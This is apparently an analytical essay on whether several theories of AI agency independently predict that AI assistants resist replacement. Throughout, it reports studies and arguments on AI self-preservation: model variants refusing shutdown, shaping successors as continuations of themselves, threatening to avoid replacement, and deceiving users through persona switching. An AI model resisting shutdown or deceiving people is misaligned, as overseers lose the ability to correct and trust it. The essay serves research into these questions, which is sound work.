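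In another scenario, the maintainer proposed to shut the system down, delete its weights and give its work to either an identical deployment running elsewhere or an unrelated AI system. A different proposal was to copy the system, which would not help with the task. The table gives averages over the five language models.

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejecting its end (percentage points) | Approves shutdown, identical substitute | Approves shutdown, unrelated substitute | Approves a copy of itself |
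|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language models | – | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 45 | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Instance | 52 | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Family | 27 | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 8 | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 24 | 84% | 13% | 45% |

Whether a variant accepts a shutdown therefore depends on what it counts as itself. Variants that identified with their weights objected to losing every copy, but mostly agreed to be shut down if the same weights kept running elsewhere. Variants that identified with the running instance objected in both cases. Variants that identified with their goal accepted an identical substitute 95% of the time, much like the expected-utility maximizer that cares only about its project.

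A system that accepts its own shutdown may still try to influence what comes after it. In another scenario, the variants could configure a more capable successor. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves, rather than an independent system that follows the operator, in 43% to 48% of answers. The original language models did so in 4%. If C covers only hindering the replacement, it excludes this kind of behavior.

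These results are all multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. They also changed identities but not goals, so the experiment can't show whether identity or goals influence resistance more. But it is evidence against a fixed boundary. If 1,200 short dialogues can move the boundary, training partly determines it, and developers could choose it.

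### Is there an agent behind the persona?

When two agent models both imply C, one may be about the network and the other about a character the network simulates. Whether they describe the same agent depends on whether the network has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether it does. They define agency roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred result.

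The shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster from horror fiction, is one extreme. On this view, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. The operating-system view is the other extreme, in which the network only runs the simulation and all the agency belongs to the Assistant.

The router view lies between them. Suppose developers train an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism that switches personas until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement although none of its characters has that goal. Marks and colleagues show how such a system could also deceive people. In their example, a network learns to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics by switching from a character who knows about events up to 2025 to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. The system deceives the user even though neither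 character lies, because the second one doesn't know the answer.

Two other views add person-like agency. Another persona might be playing the Assistant, as an actor does, and might distort the part for its own ends. Or the network might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, although the Assistant never planned to. The AI could resist being replaced on any of these views, but only on some of them would understanding the Assistant's own goals be enough to predict that resistance.

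Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect that most of the agency is in the personas. Pre-training already teaches the network to simulate characters who pursue goals, and reusing that ability is probably the simplest way for the network to fit the post-training data. But reinforcement learning can also produce agents from scratch, as it did with programs that taught themselves chess and Go. As developers do more post-training, agency outside the personas has more opportunities to develop.

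They report mixed observations. Outside the chat format, Claude usually continues text much as a network without post-training would. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a code file and completed the file. This is evidence against a strong form of the shoggoth view, on which the network's own goals should show up everywhere.

Another observation is harder to explain if the model is a pure simulator. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that promised a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. They stopped just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the same network before post-training typically gave the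 two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence decides between the views.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside the network. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, calculated each task's utility from the choices, and found a direction in the network's internal activity that predicted these utilities. When they shifted Gemma's activity for one task up along this direction and its activity for the other task down, it chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed both shifts at the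 same strength.

The direction seems to track what the current persona prefers. In Gemma's default persona, harmful tasks scored lower on it than benign ones, but when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, they scored higher. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the direction found with the Assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a weak positive correlation of 0.24. The personas appear to represent preferences in partly the same way, even though their preferences differ. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the shared preferences one might expect if a single agent were playing all the personas. They tested only a few personas, however, and could have missed an agent that represents its goals in some other way.

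These results suggest that the expected-utility model describes a persona better than a whole network. We can fit a utility function to each persona's choices, but no single function fits them all unless it also depends on which persona is active. If so, an argument for C based on the utility function of "the AI system" is about one of its personas, and the simulator argument for C is about the same persona.

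### Groves and groups

*The Pando Problem* compares AI systems with plants. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk seems to be an individual, since the others stay up if someone cuts it down, but the whole grove also seems to be one. For AI systems, the essay considers whether the individual could be one conversation, one network, a family of versions, a character that developers could recreate in a different network by fine-tuning, or a loose collective of all AI systems with similar training.

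The choice matters most when several AI systems work together or check one another. The essay suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard to produce because whatever controls each hand knows too much about the other. Copies of one network might cooperate for a related reason, even without exchanging messages. If one copy predicts how systems like itself will act, that prediction is also evidence about what it will do. In active inference, the prediction may also lead it to act that way.

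C can also be true of the system even when it is false of each conversation. Suppose all 200 of the company's conversations mention the coming replacement, and in each the assistant has a 1% chance of doing something to hinder it. A prediction that a given conversation will be harmless is almost always right. But if the conversations are independent, the chance that the assistant will do something to hinder the replacement in at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the copies influence one another or respond to the same cue, the chance could be quite different, and we can't calculate it from the 1% alone.

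*The Pando Problem* recommends asking whether a conclusion about alignment still holds when assumptions about individuality change. This is Levins's method applied to a single assumption, and Hao and Ho's results suggest that C often fails the test. The essay also calls for a better theory of agency, one that is hierarchical, coalitional or collective. Richard Ngo has proposed that such a theory should be scale-free, applying in the same way to the parts of a mind, a whole mind and a group of minds. An agent at one scale can then be a coalition of smaller agents, and the company's system can be one agent, 200 or many more, depending on the scale.

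For many predictions, though, one agent is a good enough approximation. Beckmann and Butlin describe a proposal by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman to treat each instance as an agent that tries to be helpful, honest and harmless and pursues any goals in its prompt. This simple approach often gives accurate predictions, although it fails when a conversation drifts to another persona. The experiment by Lynch and colleagues concerned single AI systems in short fictional episodes, and "the assistant" adequately describes what sent those emails.

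The approximation gets worse as C becomes more ambitious. For one assistant in one conversation, we might put the chance that the single-agent assumption leads all four models to the wrong conclusion at 1%. Their agreement in the earlier illustration would have a likelihood ratio of about 37. If C is about advanced AI systems that run as thousands of copies for months and help to train their successors, a chance of 40% is easier to defend, and the ratio falls to about 2.

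## The shared assumption that goals are internal states

Once we know what the agent is, we still have to say what it means for it to have a goal. In every derivation of C so far, something in the assistant stays fixed while its situation changes: a utility function, a shard, a character's aims or a firm expectation. We naturally picture this as a state inside the AI system that causes its actions. If that picture is wrong, all four derivations may fail together.

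We can understand a goal in at least three ways. On the internal-state view, a goal is a state inside a system that causes its behavior, so anyone who found it could change the behavior by editing it. On the pattern view, which owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a goal is a summary of what a system does, and the system has the goal to the extent that the summary predicts its behavior. On the relational view, a goal is a relation between a system and its environment, so we can't find it by studying the system alone.

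### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

A thermostat's setting is an internal goal, since turning the dial from 20 °C to 23 °C changes what the thermostat does. Someone who had never seen the dial could infer the same goal from the heating, which comes on below 20 °C and goes off above it. But if an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, the setting is still 20 °C and the switch still closes when the room is colder than that, but closing it now makes the room even colder. The setting therefore works as a goal of 20 °C only when the switch controls a heater.

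A chess program typically has a formula that scores positions, and it searches for moves that lead to high scores. The formula is an internal goal. Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful for predicting how the program would play, although nothing in its code mentioned such an aim. Getting the queen out early is therefore a goal on the pattern view but not on the internal-state view. The environment also matters, because in losing chess, where a player wins by giving away all their pieces, the same program would make much the same moves and lose.

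With a prompted language model, the three views disagree about how long a goal lasts. Suppose an operator instructs the assistant to finish a project. The weights contain nothing about this project. As the network processes the instructions, it builds representations of the task, which last as long as the cached computation for that conversation. The pattern of behavior can last much longer, because if the operator gives the same instructions in 200 conversations, an observer will see a system that pursues one project for months. If the operator deletes one line of the instructions, the goal disappears, even though the weights stay the same.

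This matters because C is about a situation that the assistant may never have faced. Suppose it has finished its project in each of 1,000 tests, none of which involved a replacement. "It finishes projects" fits that record, and so does "it finishes projects unless its operator asks it to step aside". The two summaries differ only on C. The record supports both equally, though we might prefer the first because it is simpler. If we looked inside the assistant and found that it compares plans only by whether they finish the project, we would have a much better reason to expect resistance. Arguments for C therefore rely heavily on the internal-state view, even when the theory behind them doesn't include it.

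### What a representation theorem requires

People often talk about an AI system's utility function as if it were a file stored in the system, which the system might protect from its developers. The mathematics of expected utility requires nothing of the kind. It rests on representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which concern only how an agent chooses. The philosopher Adam Bales examines what this implies for AI. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses a theorem with four conditions on preferences between prospects, meaning gambles over outcomes:

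- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability, and Z otherwise, to a gamble that gives Y with that probability, and Z otherwise.

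A preference here is only a disposition to choose, so we can infer an agent's utilities from its choices. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome in between, we find the gamble between best and worst that the agent considers equally good, and the probability of the best outcome in that gamble is the utility. If the agent is indifferent between a half-finished project and a 70% chance of a finished one (with nothing otherwise), the half-finished project has a utility of 0.7. This method works whether the system calculates utilities, follows a long list of rules or is a committee that votes consistently.

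Bales considers only the claim that advanced AI will act as if it calculated expected utilities, not the stronger claim that it will calculate them, because internal structure doesn't matter for prediction. That reason holds if we know all the system's preferences, including those about untested situations. In practice, we know only a sample of them and have to guess the rest.

The usual argument that advanced AI will meet the conditions is that agents who violate them can be exploited. Someone who starts with an apple and prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot will pay a penny for each trade and end up with an apple again, three pence poorer. Developers will put great effort into making AI systems competent, the argument goes, and a competent system will avoid such losses.

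Bales finds a fault in each part of the argument. Nobody has found a sequence of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid an absurdly small risk, but that isn't a sure loss. Even where a sure loss is possible, it matters only if someone knows the agent's preferences and has the motive and means to exploit them. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one with the fruit, and they survive in competitive markets. Consistency also gives limited protection, because fraud and threats work on perfectly consistent agents too. And it takes computation and development effort that could have gone into other abilities.

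The last fault is that unrestricted utility functions are too flexible. Even the fruit trader counts as consistent if we say that the trader values a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems to approximate expected-utility maximizers, mostly in situations they often face, and that it may be more useful to ask what goals they acquire.

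Bales also recommends using several models of advanced AI together, including expected utility and predictive processing, and calls such models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". Like Leventov's, this advice is about coverage. Bales doesn't suggest that a conclusion becomes much more credible when several of the models reach it.

### What each agent model calls a goal

The other three agent models say more about where a goal is, and each gives a different answer.

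| Agent model | What a goal is | Is it inside the AI system? | Effect of a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility function that fits the system's choices | It need not be | None, unless the function depends on the prompt |
| Shard theory | What an active shard steers toward | Yes, as a computation in the network | Other shards may become active, but the old ones remain |
| Simulator view | An aim of a simulacrum | Only while the network runs that character | It may bring about a character with other aims |
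| Active inference | An expectation that the system keeps despite contrary evidence | Usually, as a prior in the generative model | None if the prior is fixed |

Shard theory depends most on the internal-state view, and its supporters looked for shards early on. In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a small network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could often draw the mouse toward a chosen place by changing a single number in the network's internal activity. The result fits the idea of two competing influences, each with a physical location in the network. But this network had learned one task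 in one kind of environment through reinforcement learning, whereas a language model takes on new tasks with every prompt.

Most versions of active inference also place goals inside the system. But one version counts coupled pendulums as performing active inference, and in that version, saying that a system has a prior expectation can be just a way of describing its motion. The simulator view is closest to the relational view, because much of the goal comes from the prompt.

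Saying that all four models give the assistant a goal of staying in place combines four different claims. If a user asks the assistant to play a ship's computer that fears being switched off, the simulator view immediately attributes such a goal to the character. Shard theory doesn't have to, because training may never have formed a shard for staying switched on. An expected-utility theorist would want to see many more choices before saying whether there is such a goal.

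### Consistent choices in language models

If a language model's choices met the four conditions, we could assign it a utility function without looking inside. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how nearly this is so. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

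P(1 is preferred to 2) = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

Larger language models chose more consistently. In the largest, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for a system that chooses at random. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple probes of a model's internal activity could also predict the utilities, more accurately in larger models.

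Two of the findings are relevant to C. Instrumental convergence requires an agent to value some situations as means to others, and larger models did this more. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which developers had reversed the models' strongest preferences. But the models only ranked descriptions of such futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

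"Utility Engineering" concludes that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. The consistency of the models' preferences is good evidence for a pattern, at least in answers to questions about which of two outcomes they prefer. Probes that predict these preferences from the network's activations are weaker evidence for an internal goal, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use when it chooses. Gilg and colleagues went further and changed which tasks a model chose by steering it along a direction in its activations, although that direction tracked the preferences of the current persona.

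Critics questioned how much the forced choices reveal. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of the outcome, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference, since averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities fit better. They also reported that GPT-4o's choices implied valuing one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. In a discussion quoted in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika said that these exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before answering. Values that change so much after a little reasoning are unlikely to be the fixed goals of a system that plans for months.

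Training can also change the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Choosing an outcome in a questionnaire is easy, but people who really want something usually work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models also work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the preferences were again very consistent.

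Next, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the paired texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

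| What differed between the two prompts | Text that the table counts as winning | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without a demand for maximum effort | Demand for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference. Across 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, none showed a reliable improvement when the preferred outcome was at stake, while 25 did when the prompt demanded effort. The models could evidently write better than they did by default, and the poor results for harmful outcomes (one prompt promised funding for bioweapons research) show that the sponsor had some effect on their writing.

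Some readers of *Do LLMs have desires* suspected that the models recognized the scenario as fake. Ackerman answers that the models rarely expressed such doubts in their written reasoning and more often took the competition at face value. Another reader pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models had to choose one of two tasks and do it. When they made the same choice twice, the models had, in separate sessions, rated their motivation for the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than for the other. Ackerman replied that such a rating may partly be a prediction of how well the model will do the task.

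Ackerman infers that the seemingly misaligned preferences found with forced choices are probably not a safety concern. That goes beyond the evidence from the experiment, which measured effort on a task the model had to do anyway. The assistant in C chooses between actions, and sending a threat is more like picking an option than putting effort into an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences did affect donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of work. The experiment does show that we can't assume a preference found in one setting will guide behavior in another. The expected-utility argument for C needs that assumption when the utilities come from a questionnaire.

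### Measuring goals in behavior and in the network

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure how goal-directed a system is without questioning it. They consider a system goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behavior by supposing that it optimizes that function. In their example, a mouse moves around a grid that contains cheese. The score is lowest if the mouse moves at random and highest if only one move is best at each step and the mouse always makes it.

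Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering is as good a way to look for it as any other. A mouse heading for cheese might be after that piece, any piece or an end to its hunger, and we can't tell which from its path. This ambiguity is serious for C, because we may not be able to tell from the assistant's past behavior whether it would accept a capable successor. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

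On their account, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They suggest questioning the assumption that internal goals cause goal-directed behavior, and studying how such behavior emerges among interacting agents. That would make the relational view the starting point. But an ambiguous measure can still be useful, and a thermostat's setting helps cause its behavior even if we can describe its goal in several ways.

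A system may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) addresses this by estimating a model's abilities from its performance on subtasks, then measuring how fully it uses them in the whole task.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behavior and the internal representations of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its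 wasted moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

"It goes to the goal square" is a good summary of the model's behavior, but it misses the model's tendency to move toward keys, perhaps because the training text contains many games in which keys are worth having. Probes of the network's activity recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, along with plans for several moves ahead. Before the model reasoned in writing, this activity contained more information about the map and the longer plans; afterward, it contained more about the next move. So a language model can have something like an internal goal, but this one came from the prompt and was useful for a single walk.

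Another reason for looking inside, according to Arghal and colleagues, is that a system with a harmful internal goal might behave well whenever doing so serves that goal.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

If a stable goal caused an AI system's mistakes, we would expect it to make the same kind of mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a language model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

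error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If a system's average answer is off by 3 and its variance is 1, its error is 3² + 1 = 10 and its error-incoherence is 0.1. If the average answer is off by 1 and the variance is 9, the error is still 10, but the error-incoherence is 0.9.

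They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest. They also trained networks to imitate an optimizer step by step, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger.

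Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or rose with model size. The measure also doesn't account for how large the error is, so a nearly perfect system can count as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. A commenter added that good strategies are sometimes random, as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". Another defended the finding about length as extremely robust.

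The difficulty of the questions could also explain that finding, since hard questions lead to both long reasoning and scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues partly ruled this out by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Errors varied far more in the long attempts, but accuracy was about the same. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* still argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion, and *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

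The results are evidence against the simple view that one fixed goal produces most of a language model's mistakes. They provide little evidence about systems that hide a stable goal, because such a system might make no errors of the relevant kind until the tests were over. The language models tested also date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since trained their successors on much longer tasks.

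### Whether the goal carries over

The four models share the word "goal" more than they share a concept of it, which makes them more independent in one respect. If goals turned out not to be internal states, shard theory would be seriously undermined, but the mathematics of expected utility would be unaffected. However, three of the derivations of C require that whatever guided the assistant's earlier behavior still guides it when it reads the notice, and all the experiments call this into question. The utility function must cover the new situation, the task shard must activate in it, and the fixed expectation must persist through it.

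The simulator view does not need this carry-over. The notice is part of the prompt, and it may produce a character that resists even if nothing earlier in the conversation suggested one. In the earlier illustration with a 40% chance of an unsound assumption, the likelihood ratio for four agreeing models rises from 1.96 to about 6 (2.01 × 3) if only three share the assumption and the fourth is independent.

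Lynch and colleagues gave the AI systems their business goals in the prompt, so the blackmail experiment can't show which kind of goal was at work. Researchers could keep the notice of replacement the same and vary everything else in the prompt, including the assigned goal, the character and the style of the documents. Resistance that persisted through all these changes would suggest a goal in the weights, as shard theory and the fixed priors of active inference would lead us to expect. If the resistance depended on the character, the simulator view would explain it better.

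## Common intellectual origins

Expected-utility theory began in economics and active inference in neuroscience, and their founders weren't trying to predict whether AI systems would resist replacement. Shard theory and the simulator view came from people who worried about such questions. Pope and Turner posted their main essay on shard theory two days after janus published *Simulators* in September 2022. Both essays appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and on the closely related AI Alignment Forum. The people behind the four models also knew one another's work, sometimes very well.

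### From power-seeking theorems to shard theory

Before shard theory, Turner worked on the mathematics behind the expected-utility argument for C. On the website TurnTrout, Turner describes spending two years on which actions are instrumentally convergent in tiny Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. This work led to a statistical theory of optimal policies and a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Its central quantity, power, measures how well an agent in state *s* could do on average if we don't know what it wants:

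POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from that state on, with rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further step. E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the rest into an average per step.

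As a simple example of C, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An AI system that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average value of one such number, 0.5. If it stays on and can settle in any of three other states, its power is the average value of the largest of three such numbers, 0.75. For three quarters of the reward functions, at least one of those three states is better than being switched off, so the best policy is to stay on.

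Turner had early doubts about using this picture to design AI. On AXRP in September 2021, Turner called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the alignment properties we want, and cited the power-seeking paper as a reason. A critic went further and told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic's example was that we can't learn what people actually do from the arrangement of neurons that would be best for human reproduction. Turner disagreed at the time, but later called this disagreement a serious error. Turner still defends the first paper, but describes the focus on optimal policies as misleading for alignment.

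Pope then approached Turner with what Pope called a new alignment paradigm. With Charles Foster and Logan Smith, they began a series of posts called *Shard Theory* in July 2022. That summer, John Wentworth mentored a group called Team Shard, which worked on the theory in MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. According to MATS, the cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) lists Evan Hubinger and Leo Gao among the other mentors. Janus thanked both of them, and six other people, for comments on drafts of *Simulators*.

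Team Shard's overview of *Shard Theory* presents shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents". A ranking of all possible worlds is too big for a brain to store, so the brain keeps a few rough terms of it, each tied to things the person can perceive. If the shards negotiated perfectly, together they would behave much like a maximizer of a blended utility function. Turner also expects many systems of shards to settle into expected-utility maximizers, but considers this a fairly mild claim.

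There are therefore two shard arguments for C, and they rely on expected utility to different degrees. In the first, shards gradually merge into a coherent agent, which resists replacement because most goals give it a reason to. This last step is the expected-utility argument. In the second, training has rewarded the assistant for getting past obstacles, and the assistant treats its replacement as another obstacle. This argument does not require a theorem about optimal agents.

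### What the simulator view kept

Janus was also reacting to the expected-utility model. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, early alignment theorists spent the 2010s debating which design for powerful AI would be safest. The designs included agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out commands and oracles that answer questions. In the blog's account, janus argued that language models fit none of these designs.

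In *Simulators*, janus credits several people with parts of the alternative. David Chalmers had compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. A pseudonymous writer, Gurkenglas, had suggested in 2019 that models like GPT-2 might lead to superintelligence without leading to utility maximizers. Alex Flint had warned that thinking in terms of agents makes the range of possible machines seem narrower than it is. Janus also reports repeatedly making the same complaint as the writers Gwern and nostalgebraist about how researchers evaluated language models. Janus attributes the overlap to their long firsthand experience with the models. This is a good kind of common source because the models themselves helped to cause the descriptions, as a person's weight causes the readings on several scales.

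Janus kept some of the older framework, however. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal. Janus combines this with the assumption that agents are predictable in principle, and concludes that one predictor can simulate agents with any goals. Janus also still finds the theoretical arguments that agents are dangerous compelling, including instrumental convergence. The simulator view therefore replaced the expected-utility account of the network but allowed that it could still describe the characters the network simulates. Instrumental convergence would explain why a simulated character resists replacement if it does so to finish its project, but not if it does so because the training text is full of machines that resist.

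Even then the two models are connected, because some of that text comes from alignment researchers who expected AI to resist being shut down. Their reasoning may have helped to produce the behavior that the simulator view predicts. This would make C more likely to be true, although for a different reason than the researchers gave. Janus had this kind of influence in mind, and wrote *Simulators* partly so that GPT could refer to its concepts.

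### How active inference entered the discussion

Kulveit is the main link between active inference and the other models. Before founding the Alignment of Complex Systems group, he worked on alignment and existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. On the AXRP podcast, he said that much of the discussion of simulators was "basically reinventing stuff" already described in active inference or predictive processing.

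In a comment on the essay in which Kulveit and rosehadshar translated between the simulator and active-inference models, janus largely agreed with the translation. Janus said they hadn't known about active inference or predictive processing when they wrote *Simulators*, but had since merged the ideas in their own thinking. We have only janus's word that they hadn't known, but it fits *Simulators*, which starts from the way GPT is trained and traces the method back to Claude Shannon's 1951 work on predicting letters.

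The merger changed what janus expected of AI systems. In *Simulators*, the network itself had no motive to resist shutdown. In the later comment, janus wrote that a predictor whose outputs affect what it learns next would presumably come to act on the world to make it more predictable. Kulveit traced self-interest in animals to fixed priors, but janus was unsure where such a predictor would get anything like it. The merged view therefore includes a motive for resistance that comes from active inference.

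Kulveit also wrote the comment questioning the shard theory post's originality. Kulveit thought most of the post's claims were at least approximately true, but almost none of the true ones were original. Most had already appeared in the literature on active inference and predictive processing, or in work that treats a mind as several agents. To Kulveit, the new claims mostly seemed confused, and the new vocabulary seemed to make the older research harder to find.

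Kulveit had written on a related subject a few years earlier and so isn't a neutral judge, but other evidence supports the charge. CHAI names predictive processing as one of the theories from which Pope and Turner started. Kaj Sotala pointed out that his earlier series of posts on multi-agent models of mind already described parts of the mind sending competing bids to a mechanism that selects one. Lawrence Chan, who had published a summary of shard theory, agreed that shard theory and Sotala's models had a lot in common and regretted not reviewing Sotala's posts first.

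Turner came closest to replying, in a different discussion and without naming Kulveit. Turner had felt "gaslit" by people who said that everyone already knew these ideas, or that they themselves had invented them long ago, but who didn't seem to understand them. Turner also distinguished shard theory, which is about how intelligence gradually grows out of interlocking heuristics, from the common view that a network is just a set of heuristics.

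Kulveit's comment also shows that the two models aren't identical. Turner argues that genes can't directly give people a fear of death, because the brain learns the concept of death and doesn't store it in a predictable place. Kulveit counts this among the confused claims, arguing that evolution had already built circuits that track the state of the body and only had to connect the learning brain to them. If Turner had merely renamed active inference, he would have had no reason to disagree with it about this.

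The links between the six pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Historical link |
|---|---|
| Expected utility and shard theory | Turner worked on both; Team Shard's overview describes shards as parts of a utility function |
| Expected utility and simulators | Janus rejected the model for networks but kept the orthogonality thesis |
| Expected utility and active inference | Separate beginnings, with later work on translating between them |
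| Shard theory and simulators | Same forums, same week and overlapping circles of researchers, but no clear borrowing |
| Shard theory and active inference | Pope and Turner borrowed from predictive processing |
| Simulators and active inference | Janus arrived at similar ideas separately and later merged them |

### Discovery, borrowing and merging

Janus and the founders of active inference independently arrived at the idea that a system can learn to predict its inputs and then generate new ones from the same model. That makes the idea less likely to be a quirk of one field. But if the simulator and active-inference models share a false assumption about agents or goals, a conclusion based on both could still be wrong.

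How much harm a borrowed idea does to independence depends on how well supported the idea is. Shard theory takes from predictive processing the idea that people learn a model of the world by predicting what they will perceive. If that idea is well confirmed, sharing it does little harm, just as two instruments can both safely rely on wave optics. The shard argument that ends with a coherent, power-seeking agent borrows a more doubtful idea, instrumental convergence. If instrumental convergence fails for real AI systems, both that argument and the expected-utility argument fail, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent arguments.

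Merging the models doesn't weaken arguments that people made beforehand, just as a witness's statement keeps its value if the witness later talks to other witnesses. What matters is when someone derived C and from which version of the model. *Simulators* is a separate source on what predictors do. But if a simulator theorist now expects a network to resist replacement because it wants its predictions to come true, that argument comes from active inference, and the simulator view adds no further support.

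### When a common origin makes models dependent

None of these links proves that the models are dependent. A common origin, like a shared assumption, does harm only if it makes the models more likely to be wrong together. It can do this by passing on an error. It can also distort the evidence by affecting which answers we hear.

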